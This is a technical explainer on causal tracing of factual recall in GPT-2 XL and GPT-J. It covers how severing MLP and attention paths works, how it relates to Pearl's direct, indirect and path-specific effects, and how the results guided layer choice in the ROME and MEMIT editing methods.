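# Severing MLP and attention paths in causal tracing of factual recall

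## What is causal tracing, and what question did it leave open?

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a fact passes through a language model between the prompt and the answer. The experimenter damages the part of the model's input that names the fact's subject, so that the correct answer becomes unlikely, then restores one internal value to what it was before the damage and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and used it to decide which weights to change in Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), their technique for replacing one fact in a model with another. They ran most of their measurements on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

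### From tokens to hidden states

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for each possible next token. In between, it keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text, and passes these vectors through its layers in order. The vector for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. If $h_i^{(l)}$ stands for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, each layer computes

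$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The layer's attention module produces the term $a_i^{(l)}$, and its MLP module (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) produces the term $m_i^{(l)}$. The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding, which depends only on the token and its position in the text.

The modules differ in what they take as input:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attention}^{(l)}\left(\text{all } h_j^{(l-1)} \text{ with } j \le i\right)$$

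$$m_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The attention formula contains the hidden states of token $i$ and every token before it, while the MLP formula contains only that of token $i$. The MLP normalises the sum in the brackets, multiplies it by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. It can therefore use information about other tokens only if attention has already added it to token $i$'s vector. Only attention moves information between tokens, and it does so only forwards through the text.

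The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the last layer. In a prompt about the Space Needle, any information from the name that affects the answer must therefore move from the name's tokens to the last token, and only attention can move it. It is much less obvious what attention and the MLPs each do to the vectors at the name's tokens before attention moves the information, and causal tracing is a way to study this.

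### Three runs on one prompt

The standard example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". The model splits the prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The first four name the subject, so the last subject token is "le". The model predicts the answer from the final token, "downtown". Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a replication in a code notebook, works through this prompt with numbers.

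In the clean run, the model processes the unaltered prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. The next most likely output is "Bellev", the beginning of "Bellevue", at 0.3%. The experimenter saves the hidden states, attention outputs and MLP outputs from this run.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 2.6%. "Los" and "San" are now the top predictions, at a little over 3% each, followed closely by Toronto, Chicago and Houston. The model still predicts a city because the other three tokens, "is in downtown", are intact, but it has lost the information about which city.

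The restored run repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, except that the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the copy saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, restoring that one vector was enough to undo the effect of the noise. Testing every token at every layer takes 7 × 48 = 336 restored runs for this prompt alone and produces a map of where restoration helps.

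After an overwrite at "le", every later layer at that token starts from a clean vector, although attention there can still draw on the noisy vectors at "The", "Space" and "Need". Attention at later tokens can also draw on the repaired vector. A restored run therefore measures the combined effect of the restored state and all the later computation that depends on it.

### Total effect and indirect effect

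Meng and colleagues took their measures from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable. Let $o$ be the correct answer, $\mathbb{P}[o]$ its probability in the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is what the corruption costs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

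The indirect effect of a hidden state is what restoring that state wins back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ is the answer's probability in the corrupted run with $h_i^{(l)}$ reset to its clean value. For the Space Needle prompt, the total effect is 0.976 − 0.026, or 95 percentage points. Averaging each effect over many facts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect (AIE).

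To compute average effects, Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and corrupted each one ten times with fresh noise. The model is typically much less confident about these facts than in the Space Needle example. The correct answer has a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 points. The AIE figures need to be compared with this total, because it is the most that a restoration can be expected to recover on average.

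| What the experimenter restores | Where | AIE (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Final token, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 |

The last figure follows from the paper's statement that this restoration raises the answer's probability to 16.5%. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 47. For the first row, the main text gives a gain of 8.7 points, but an appendix puts the average probability after the best restoration at 15.0%, which would be a gain of about 6.5 points.

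### The early site and the late site

Restoring a single hidden state, out of the hundreds in the grid, recovers nearly half of the average total effect. Hidden states with this kind of influence occur in two places.

The late site is the final token in the last layers. It is almost guaranteed to exist, since the model computes its answer from the final token's last hidden state, and restoring that vector restores the answer completely. The early site, the last subject token in the early and middle layers, was the discovery, because nothing in the architecture requires a single vector at "le", thirty layers before the output and three tokens before the end of the prompt, to matter so much. A natural explanation for why the site falls on the last subject token is that attention only runs forwards, so "le" is the first token whose vector can contain information about the whole name.

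The pattern holds on average, but not for every fact. When the prompt is about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly matters. The best layer also varies from fact to fact. Restoring the most effective state at the last subject token for each fact raises the answer's probability to 19.5% on average, well above the average for any fixed layer.

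The two sites also appear in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran the same three runs on LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. All four showed an early site driven mainly by MLPs and a late site driven mainly by attention, though the early peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. The MLPs' larger role at the early site is less consistent across models, since Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found a larger effect for early attention outputs than for MLP outputs in Qwen-based models.

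### Splitting the early site into MLP and attention

A hidden state is a running sum. By the end of layer 15, the vector at "le" is the sum of the embedding, sixteen attention outputs and sixteen MLP outputs. Restoring it restores all of them at once, so we can't tell from the 8.7 points which module was responsible for the effect.

Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring any single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over many layers. They then restored the outputs of one module type across ten adjacent layers, from four below the chosen layer to five above it. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP outputs recovers about a third of the lost probability (6.6 points), while restoring ten attention outputs recovers less than a tenth (1.6 points). At the final token,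 attention dominates instead.

Based on their traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties associated with it. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the final token.

The 6.6 points are the joint effect of ten layers, so dividing by ten does not give each layer's contribution. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the window method with restoring each MLP layer alone and adding up the effects. With the original noise and probability measure, the windows gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sums, and the single-layer peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. They suggest that a run of clean outputs may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the restored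 layers, and that several layers may jointly achieve something that none achieves alone.

The size of the MLP peak also depends on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower"). They worry that heavy noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. Meng and colleagues had varied the shape of the noise and found smaller effects that were still large enough to trace, but they did not try replacing the name. The location of the early site looks more trustworthy than the exact size of the effect measured there.

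### What restoration cannot settle

Suppose the experimenter restores the hidden state at "le" after layer 5 and "Seattle" becomes likely again. This result has at least two possible explanations. The vector may already contain the location by layer 5, so that attention only has to move it to "downtown". Or the vector may contain only enough to identify the Space Needle, and the MLPs from layer 6 onwards, which now receive a clean input, supply the location. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't interfere with the later layers, so the indirect effect could be the same in both cases.

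The module figures do not distinguish between them. Restoring ten MLP outputs in a corrupted run brings back part of the answer, but this does not show whether a clean hidden state at layer 5 would fail to bring back the answer without such outputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general distinction as one between sufficiency and necessity. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour, but finding out what the behaviour depends on requires withholding clean values.

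They add a warning that applies to the 6.6 points. A clean value saved from layer 15 was computed in a run where every earlier layer was also clean. They illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, while restoring the head's output alone does nothing, even though the circuit needs the head. Similarly, the clean MLP outputs at "le" may depend substantially on attention outputs that earlier layers had already added there.

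Recent work on a different architecture has run into a related limit: restoring a whole layer's output succeeded but left open which parts of the layer were responsible. Some models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored the combined output of one such layer at the final token and recovered part of the model's preference for the true answer in two models. When they then restored single experts, one expert in Qwen3-30B accounted for about half of the recovery, but in Mixtral-8x7B the expert they had singled out did worse than other active experts in the same layer.

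Restoring the hidden state at the last subject token leaves open what the later layers contribute. In an ordinary restored run, every later module can still respond to the restored state, so the run cannot distinguish a state that already holds the answer from one that still needs MLPs or attention at the same token to produce it. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to keep the restored state and stop the later modules from responding to it, as Meng and colleagues did in their severing experiment.

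## How is a path severed, step by step?

Severing repeats the restored run but holds every MLP output at the restored token to its value from the corrupted run. The clean vector still travels up through the layers at that token, but the MLPs there produce what they would have produced without it. A companion version holds the attention outputs fixed instead. Meng and colleagues describe the method in a single paragraph, and most of its properties follow from the layer formulas.

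### The procedure

Suppose "le" is token $i$ in the Space Needle prompt, and the experimenter wants to know what effect its hidden state after layer 15 can have without the MLPs above it. The clean copy of that state comes from an ordinary clean run.

1. Run the prompt with noise on the subject's embeddings and save the output of every MLP at "le". Call these vectors $m_{i*}^{(k)}$, where $k$ is the layer and the star marks the corrupted run. The probability of "Seattle" in this run is the baseline.
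2. Run the prompt again with the same noise. Replace the hidden state at "le" after layer 15 with its clean copy, and force the MLP outputs at "le" to the saved values.
3. Read the probability of "Seattle" and subtract the baseline.
4. Repeat for every layer, every noise draw and every fact, then average the results for each layer.

To sever attention, the experimenter saves the attention outputs $a_{i*}^{(k)}$ in step 1, forces those in step 2 and lets the MLPs run freely. The ordinary indirect effect and its two severed versions differ only in what the experimenter sets by hand:

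$$\mathrm{IE}(l) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{MLP severed}}(l) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)},\,m_{i*}^{(k)}\,(k>l)}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{attention severed}}(l) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,h_i^{(l)},\,a_{i*}^{(k)}\,(k>l)}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

In pseudocode, for a model with layers 0 to L−1:

```
for each fact (prompt, answer o, last subject token i):
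    clean = run(prompt)                    # save h_i[l] for all l
    for each noise draw e:
        base = run(prompt, noise=e)        # save m_i[k] and a_i[k] for all k
        for l in 0 .. L-1:
            fix = {h_i[l]: clean.h_i[l]}
            p      = run(prompt, noise=e, set=fix)
            p_mlp  = run(prompt, noise=e, set=fix + {m_i[k]: base.m_i[k], k > l})
            p_attn = run(prompt, noise=e, set=fix + {a_i[k]: base.a_i[k], k > l})
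            record p, p_mlp and p_attn, each minus base.prob(o)
average the records for each l over facts and draws
```

With $R$ noise draws, this takes $1 + R(1 + 3L)$ forward passes per fact. For GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and ten draws, that is 1,451 passes per fact and about 1.45 million for 1,000 facts. One corrupted run per draw is enough for all layers and both kinds of severing, because the run does not depend on $l$. The experiment is practical because the prompts are short, the draws can share a batch, and it covers only one token per prompt.

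The README of the ROME code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, describes a notebook for ordinary tracing but does not mention severing. Anyone who implements severing from scratch has to decide which layers to freeze and how to handle the noise.

### Which layers the freeze affects

Freezing a module has an effect only if the module is above layer $l$. The overwrite happens at the end of layer $l$, so everything the model computes before that, at every token, is identical to the corrupted run. With $l = 15$, forcing the MLP output of layer 3 to its stored value replaces a vector with itself. The same is true of layer 15's own MLP, which runs before the overwrite. The first MLP whose output the freeze changes is in layer 16. Code that forces the outputs in all 48 layers therefore gives the same results as code that forces only those above $l$.

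When $l$ is the last layer, there are no later layers to sever, so the severed and unsevered effects must be equal. For "le", both are zero, because the model's prediction is computed from the state at "downtown" and no attention layer remains to move information there.

### Why the noise must match

The argument about the lower layers holds only if steps 1 and 2 use the same noise. Subtracting the baseline would still work with different noise, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but freezing the outputs would not. If the saved outputs came from one draw and the second run used another, forcing the outputs in layers up to $l$ would change the vector at "le". The later tokens, which also read "le" in those layers, would then receive a mix of two different corruptions of the name. Above $l$, the frozen outputs would come from a different corruption than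 the attention outputs around them. The severed curve could then fall below the unsevered one partly because of the mismatch, and the experimenter would mistake this for an effect of the MLPs.

Freezing the outputs without restoring anything tests whether the severed run uses the same noise as the corrupted baseline run. If it does, the severed run reproduces the baseline probability up to rounding. Arora's replication of ordinary causal tracing draws the noise once from a fixed seed and stores it, and doing the same in a severing experiment would make the noise match automatically.

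### Which routes stay open

Let a tilde mark values in the severed run. Adding up the layer updates from $l$ to any higher layer $k$, and subtracting the same sum for the corrupted run, gives for the version with severed MLPs

$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} - h_{i*}^{(k)} = \left(h_i^{(l)} - h_{i*}^{(l)}\right) + \sum_{r=l+1}^{k}\left(\tilde a_i^{(r)} - a_{i*}^{(r)}\right)$$

The MLP terms cancel because they are the same in both runs. The first bracket is the repair, which reaches every higher layer at full size through the skip connection, the term $h_i^{(l-1)}$ that carries the previous layer's vector forward unchanged. The sum adds up the changes the repair causes in attention's output at "le". When the experimenter severs attention instead, the attention terms cancel and the sum runs over the MLP differences $\tilde m_i^{(r)} - m_{i*}^{(r)}$. Freezing both modules would leave only the first bracket.

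| Route from the restored state at token $i$ | No severing | MLPs severed | Attention severed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip connection at token $i$ | open | open | open |
| MLPs at token $i$ above layer $l$ | open | closed | open |
| Attention outputs at token $i$ above layer $l$ | open | open | closed |
| Attention at later tokens, reading from token $i$ | open | open | open |
| MLPs at later tokens | open | open | open |

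In the fourth row, freezing the attention outputs at "le" fixes what attention adds to "le". Attention can still carry information from "le" to "downtown", because it does so through the attention output at "downtown", which neither version freezes. If the experimenter also blocked that route and the routes from "le" to the tokens in between, repairing any state at "le" would always have zero effect, since the repair could never reach the answer.

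The table leaves out the tokens before "le" because they come too early in the text for the overwrite to affect them. Their vectors are the same in the corrupted, restored and severed runs.

### Models that run attention and MLP in parallel

GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, computes the two modules side by side. Its MLP reads the same incoming vector as its attention module, without the attention output that GPT-2 adds first:

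$$m_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

The algorithm is the same for parallel models, because the layer still adds both outputs to the vector. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) severed both module types in GPT-J on 501 facts with ten noise draws each, using the ROME project's code. By the count above, this would take about 430,000 forward passes. According to a footnote in the ROME paper, its methods also apply to parallel models. The footnote gives the sequential order as attention after MLP, the reverse of the paper's own formula.

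The design changes what the first MLP above the restored state receives. In GPT-J, the MLP in layer $l+1$ receives exactly the clean $h_i^{(l)}$, so it produces its clean output unless the experimenter freezes it. In GPT-2, the same MLP receives the clean vector plus an attention output that is still partly noisy, so its output is only partly restored. Severing attention therefore changes the input of that MLP in GPT-2, but in GPT-J it cannot affect any MLP at that token before layer $l+2$.

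### Similar procedures that differ in detail

Several papers describe interventions that sound like severing. *PRISM Edit* (2026), on editing facts whose answers change over time, restores the MLP output at one token and layer "while keeping" the attention output there corrupted, and then does the reverse. This cuts no path, because modules in later layers can still respond to the restored output. Restoring only the MLP output leaves that layer's attention output corrupted anyway, since nothing upstream of it has changed.

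Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, applied severing to ATLAS, a model that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. Before restoring anything, they save the module outputs from the corrupted run, which they call "zero states" although the vectors are not zeros. In their example, they restore the attention output at one token and layer, which is much less than a whole hidden state, and then reset all the MLP layers to the saved values.

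Choe and colleagues start from a restored state and replace the target module's activation with its corrupted counterpart. They describe doing this at particular layers, whereas the original procedure freezes a module type at every layer above the restored state. In a separate knockout experiment, they set module outputs at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers. A result from one of these procedures may not hold for another, even when both papers use the word "severing".

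### Direct and indirect effects

The theory behind the procedure comes from causal inference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2001, considers a cause $X$, an outcome $Y$ and the intermediate variables $Z$ between them. Let $x^*$ be the reference value of the cause and $x$ its new value, and let $Y_x$ and $Z_x$ be the values that $Y$ and $Z$ take when someone sets the cause to $x$. The average natural direct and indirect effects are

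$$\mathrm{NDE} = E\left(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\right) - E\left(Y_{x^*}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NIE} = E\left(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\right) - E\left(Y_{x^*}\right)$$

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variables keep the values they would have had without the change. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays fixed but the intermediate variables take the values they would have had if it had changed. Ordinary causal tracing measures the indirect effect, where $x^*$ is the noisy name, $x$ the clean name, $Z$ a single hidden state and $Y$ the answer's probability. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues also considered measuring the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative.

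These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from "controlled" effects, in which the experimenter sets the intermediate variable to a chosen value. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero because aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect at some positive dose of aspirin is not zero. Severing measures a natural effect because the frozen MLP outputs are the ones the model produced for the noisy name. A knockout that sets the outputs to zero imposes a value that the model may never produce.

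Pearl also shows why subtraction is risky. In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In general, the relation is

$$\mathrm{TE}(x, x^*) = \mathrm{NIE}(x, x^*) - \mathrm{NDE}(x^*, x)$$

where the last term is the direct effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. Transformers are not linear, so there is no guarantee that what one route contributes and what the others contribute will sum to the whole.

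### Path-specific effects

Holding a whole variable fixed is sometimes too crude, because the same variable may lie on a route of interest and on a route to exclude. Pearl illustrates this with a small model in which $X$ affects $Z$, both affect $W$, and $Z$ and $W$ affect $Y$. Leaving out the background variables, the equations are

$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x), \qquad y = f_Y(z, w)$$

To isolate the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, Pearl replaces some of the inputs with their reference values:

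$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w), \qquad z^* = f_Z(x^*)$$

$Z$ now has its new value where it feeds $W$ and its old value where it feeds $Y$. The path-specific effect is the total effect of $X$ on $Y$ in this modified model.

Ordinary causal tracing already uses two versions of the same hidden state. When the experimenter restores the state at "le" after layer 15, the clean layer-14 vector at "le" contributes to the restored state, but the next token, "is", still reads the noisy layer-14 vector through attention. Severing the MLP paths blocks more inputs, so each MLP at "le" above layer 15 computes its output as if it had received the noisy vector, even if the actual vector has changed. The ROME paper calls the result a path-specific effect "for paths that avoid MLP computations".

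Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give a medical example with nearly the same structure. The drug AZT affects the survival of AIDS patients directly, but it can also cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. They compare AZT's total effect on survival with the effect it would have if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The severed and unsevered curves make the same comparison, with the restored state in place of AZT and the MLPs in place of the antibiotics.

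They prove that experiments on a population of patients cannot, in general, determine this effect. The problem is that pneumonia affects survival by two routes, an open one (it is dangerous in itself) and a blocked one (through the antibiotics). Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. The hidden states at "le" are like pneumonia, because each one feeds the next layer through an open skip connection and a blocked MLP.

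By this criterion, nobody could estimate the severed effect in human patients, and Pearl notes that repeatable tests on the same person are rarely feasible. With a language model, the experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the repair and record every internal value. Farahani and Johansson write that indirect effects in general are straightforward to compute in language models because we can observe the model on both inputs.

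The comparison also gives a more basic reason to match the noise. Pearl defines the effects for one individual in fixed background circumstances, written $u$. In causal tracing, $u$ includes the noise draw. A severed run that takes its MLP outputs from a different draw is like giving one patient the dose of antibiotics that another patient would have needed.

### Severing as a path patch

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, turned this idea into a general tool for neural networks. Wang and colleagues had introduced path patching in 2022 to study how one attention head influences another, and the later paper extended it to any set of paths from input to output. Its running example is a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ and skip connections:

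$$G(x) = f_1\left(f_0(x) + x\right) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times on the right, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label produces a function of four inputs:

$$G_T(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = f_1\left(f_0(x_1) + x_2\right) + f_0(x_3) + x_4$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the experimenter feeds a different input into $x_1$ and the ordinary input into the other three. If the output stays the same, the path from $f_0$ into $f_1$ does not matter for the behaviour being tested. In general, the experimenter picks a set of paths $P$, then sends a reference input $x_r$ along those paths and a counterfactual input $x_c$ along all the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

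Severing is a case of path patching, where $x_r$ is the clean prompt and $x_c$ is the same prompt with noise on the subject. In the ordinary restored run, $P$ contains every path that passes through $h_i^{(l)}$. In the run with severed MLPs, $P$ contains only the paths that pass through $h_i^{(l)}$ and afterwards avoid every MLP at token $i$. Severing attention instead excludes the paths that go through a later attention output at token $i$.

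In GPT-2, a signal at "le" can get from one layer to the next in four ways if all attention heads count as one: through the skip connection, through attention, through the MLP, or through attention and then the MLP. From layer 15 to layer 47 that makes $4^{32}$ routes, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, not counting those that leave "le" along the way. Severing either module type leaves two ways per layer and about 4.3 billion routes. (GPT-J has three ways per layer before severing, because attention cannot feed the MLP of the same layer.) Storing 32 output vectors and freezing the modules to them is enough to block all the excluded routes, because each one runs through a frozen output.

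Path patching, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it, usually starts from the intact model, disturbs the paths that should be unimportant under a hypothesis, and averages the absolute size of the change in output. Severing starts from the damaged model and averages the signed change in a single probability. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that signed averages can hide errors when gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. The AIE is a signed average, so the average curves with and without severing can coincide even if severing raises the answer's probability for some facts and lowers it for others.

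One of their experiments also compared cutting paths separately with cutting them together. They studied induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated phrase by looking up what followed it the first time, in a small two-layer model with no MLPs. For each of a head's three inputs (query, key and value), they wrote down a simple hypothesis about which paths matter. Tested separately, the three hypotheses explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. When they cut all the supposedly unimportant paths at once, the figure fell to 28.2%. Likewise, the results of severing the MLPs and severing attention separately do not determine what would happen if the experimenter froze both.

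## What did severing show in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J?

Meng and colleagues ran the severing experiment on GPT-2 XL for the ROME paper and on GPT-J later in 2022, and found the same pattern in both models. When they froze the MLP outputs at the last subject token, restoring a hidden state in the lower layers recovered much less of the answer, or none of it. Freezing the attention outputs there instead hardly changed the recovery. Both times, they used the result to help decide which layers to edit, and other researchers soon objected to using it that way.

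### The average curves in GPT-2 XL

The experiment used the same 1,000 facts as ordinary tracing, with ten noise draws each. Meng and colleagues had found these facts by having GPT-2 XL continue sentences from CounterFact, their dataset for testing edits. They kept a text if the correct object appeared in the continuation before any other capitalised word, and used the text before that object as the prompt. The results therefore describe how the model recalls facts it gets right, and a prompt can include words the model generated.

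Without severing, the AIE peaks at 8.7 points for the state after layer 15. Meng and colleagues report that with the MLPs severed, states in the lowest layers lose their effect, while states in higher layers keep most of theirs. They put the changeover at about layer 18, roughly two fifths of the way up the model. They read that number from a plot of the severed curves and published no table of values.

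For the Space Needle prompt, the clean vector at "le" after layer 1 contains the token's embedding plus the outputs of two attention modules and two MLPs. If that prompt follows the average, restoring this vector helps as long as the MLPs above can respond to it. If their outputs are held at the values they had for the noisy name, restoring it has almost no effect, so the vector does not yet contain the location in a form that later tokens can use. A clean vector from layer 30 already includes the outputs of 31 clean MLPs, and restoring it remains mostly effective even if the remaining 17 cannot respond.

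Ordinary tracing could not show whether a low-layer vector already contains the answer. The results of severing the MLPs suggest that, on average over these facts, it does not, and that the model needs the later MLPs to produce the answer. Severing attention produced no such transition between low and high layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact.

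### Ten traces of single facts

An average can hide very different cases. In an appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues show ten individual traces, each plotting the indirect effect at one token by layer, with and without the MLPs severed. They don't show matching traces with attention severed.

Five of the traces look like the average. In these, restoring any one of a range of hidden states at the last subject token has a strong effect. Freezing the MLP outputs removes this effect in the early layers but not in the later ones.

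The other five traces come from only three prompts. The decisive states are at "Mitsubishi" in the prompt about Mitsubishi Electric and at "Madame" in a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died. For each of these two prompts, Meng and colleagues plotted one trace at the decisive token and one at the last subject token. Restoring the clean state at one of these last tokens lowers the answer's probability. In the fifth trace, the last subject token has a weak effect and no other token in the name stands out.

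For facts like these, the state at the last subject token has little effect, so severing there removes little, and including such facts in the average makes the gap smaller than it is for typical facts. The Montesson case also raises a doubt about what the experiment measures. A French title is a good hint that someone died in France, so the model may be guessing from the title without having stored a fact about this particular woman.

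Meng and colleagues call the ten cases representative but do not report how many of the 1,000 facts fit the typical pattern, so the even split between typical and atypical traces doesn't show how common each kind is. Another of their measurements suggests that the most effective place to restore MLP outputs varies a good deal between facts. Restoring the best ten-layer window for each fact, at any token, raises the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean run's 27.0%, while the best fixed window reaches only 15.0%. Taking the maximum over many noisy measurements inflates the first figure, but probably does not explain the whole difference.

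### The repeat in GPT-J

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes thousands of facts into a model at once. To find which layers MEMIT should edit, Meng and colleagues repeated the severing experiment on GPT-J with 501 true statements that the model completes correctly. Severing the MLPs produced a large gap from the unsevered curve, which shrank after layer 8, while severing attention did not shift the curve. Like the ROME paper, this paper reports the values only in a plot.

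| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 48 | 28 |
| Facts and noise draws | 1,000 facts, 10 draws | 501 facts, 10 draws |
| MLPs severed | Lowest layers lose their effect, higher layers keep most of it | Large gap that diminishes after layer 8 |
| Attention severed | No similar gap | No shift |
| Layers chosen for editing | 18 (ROME) | 3 to 8 (MEMIT) |

In GPT-2 XL, restoring ten attention outputs at the last subject token never recovered more than 1.6 points on average. In GPT-J, however, restoring them in the earliest layers had a strong effect, which at first sight suggests that attention helps recall the fact.

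The ROME paper had already reported this difference for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In it, Meng and colleagues suggested two explanations. Attention weights might store more of the factual knowledge in these models. Or, because these models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, attention might have to gather the subject's name within one or two layers, while GPT-2 XL can do so over more.

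In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues chose the second kind of explanation. They think the early effect reflects attention recognising the name and joining its tokens together. Their evidence against a larger role for attention is that the curve stayed flat. If the restored state needed attention at the last subject token to bring back the answer, freezing attention there should have lowered that state's effect. They write only that this "suggests" attention is not an important mediator, and the caution is justified, because the curve can stay flat even where attention matters.

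### From the gap to a choice of layers

ROME changes the weights of one MLP. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 in GPT-2 XL because it lies at the centre of the MLP effects in ordinary tracing and near the transition in the severed curve. They think of the MLPs as a memory in which the key is a vector that identifies the subject and the value is what the memory returns for it. On this view, layer 18 is about where the MLPs' outputs stop serving as keys for later layers and begin to serve as values.

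For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J because they reasoned that MLP computation is important at the layers where the gap is largest. The largest gap may not mark the right MLPs, though, since the gap at a given layer comes from freezing the MLPs above it.

MEMIT spreads each new fact over the chosen layers. It first finds a vector $z$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits the MLPs from layer 3 upwards. At layer $l$, the change it tries to add to the MLP's output is

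$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(8)}}{8 - l + 1}$$

where $h^{(8)}$ is the current hidden state after layer 8. Layer 3 therefore supplies a sixth of the difference. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after that edit, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every edit hits its target exactly, and later layers do not react to the earlier edits, each layer contributes the same amount. The method works this way because a hidden state is a sum, so several layers can share one change, and smaller changes tend to do less damage.

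ROME and MEMIT both edit well on CounterFact, where each record contains a false statement for the model to adopt, such as a wrong city for a landmark. On 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. MEMIT wrote 10,000 such statements into GPT-J and scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and 88.6% on rephrasings. GPT-J's score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

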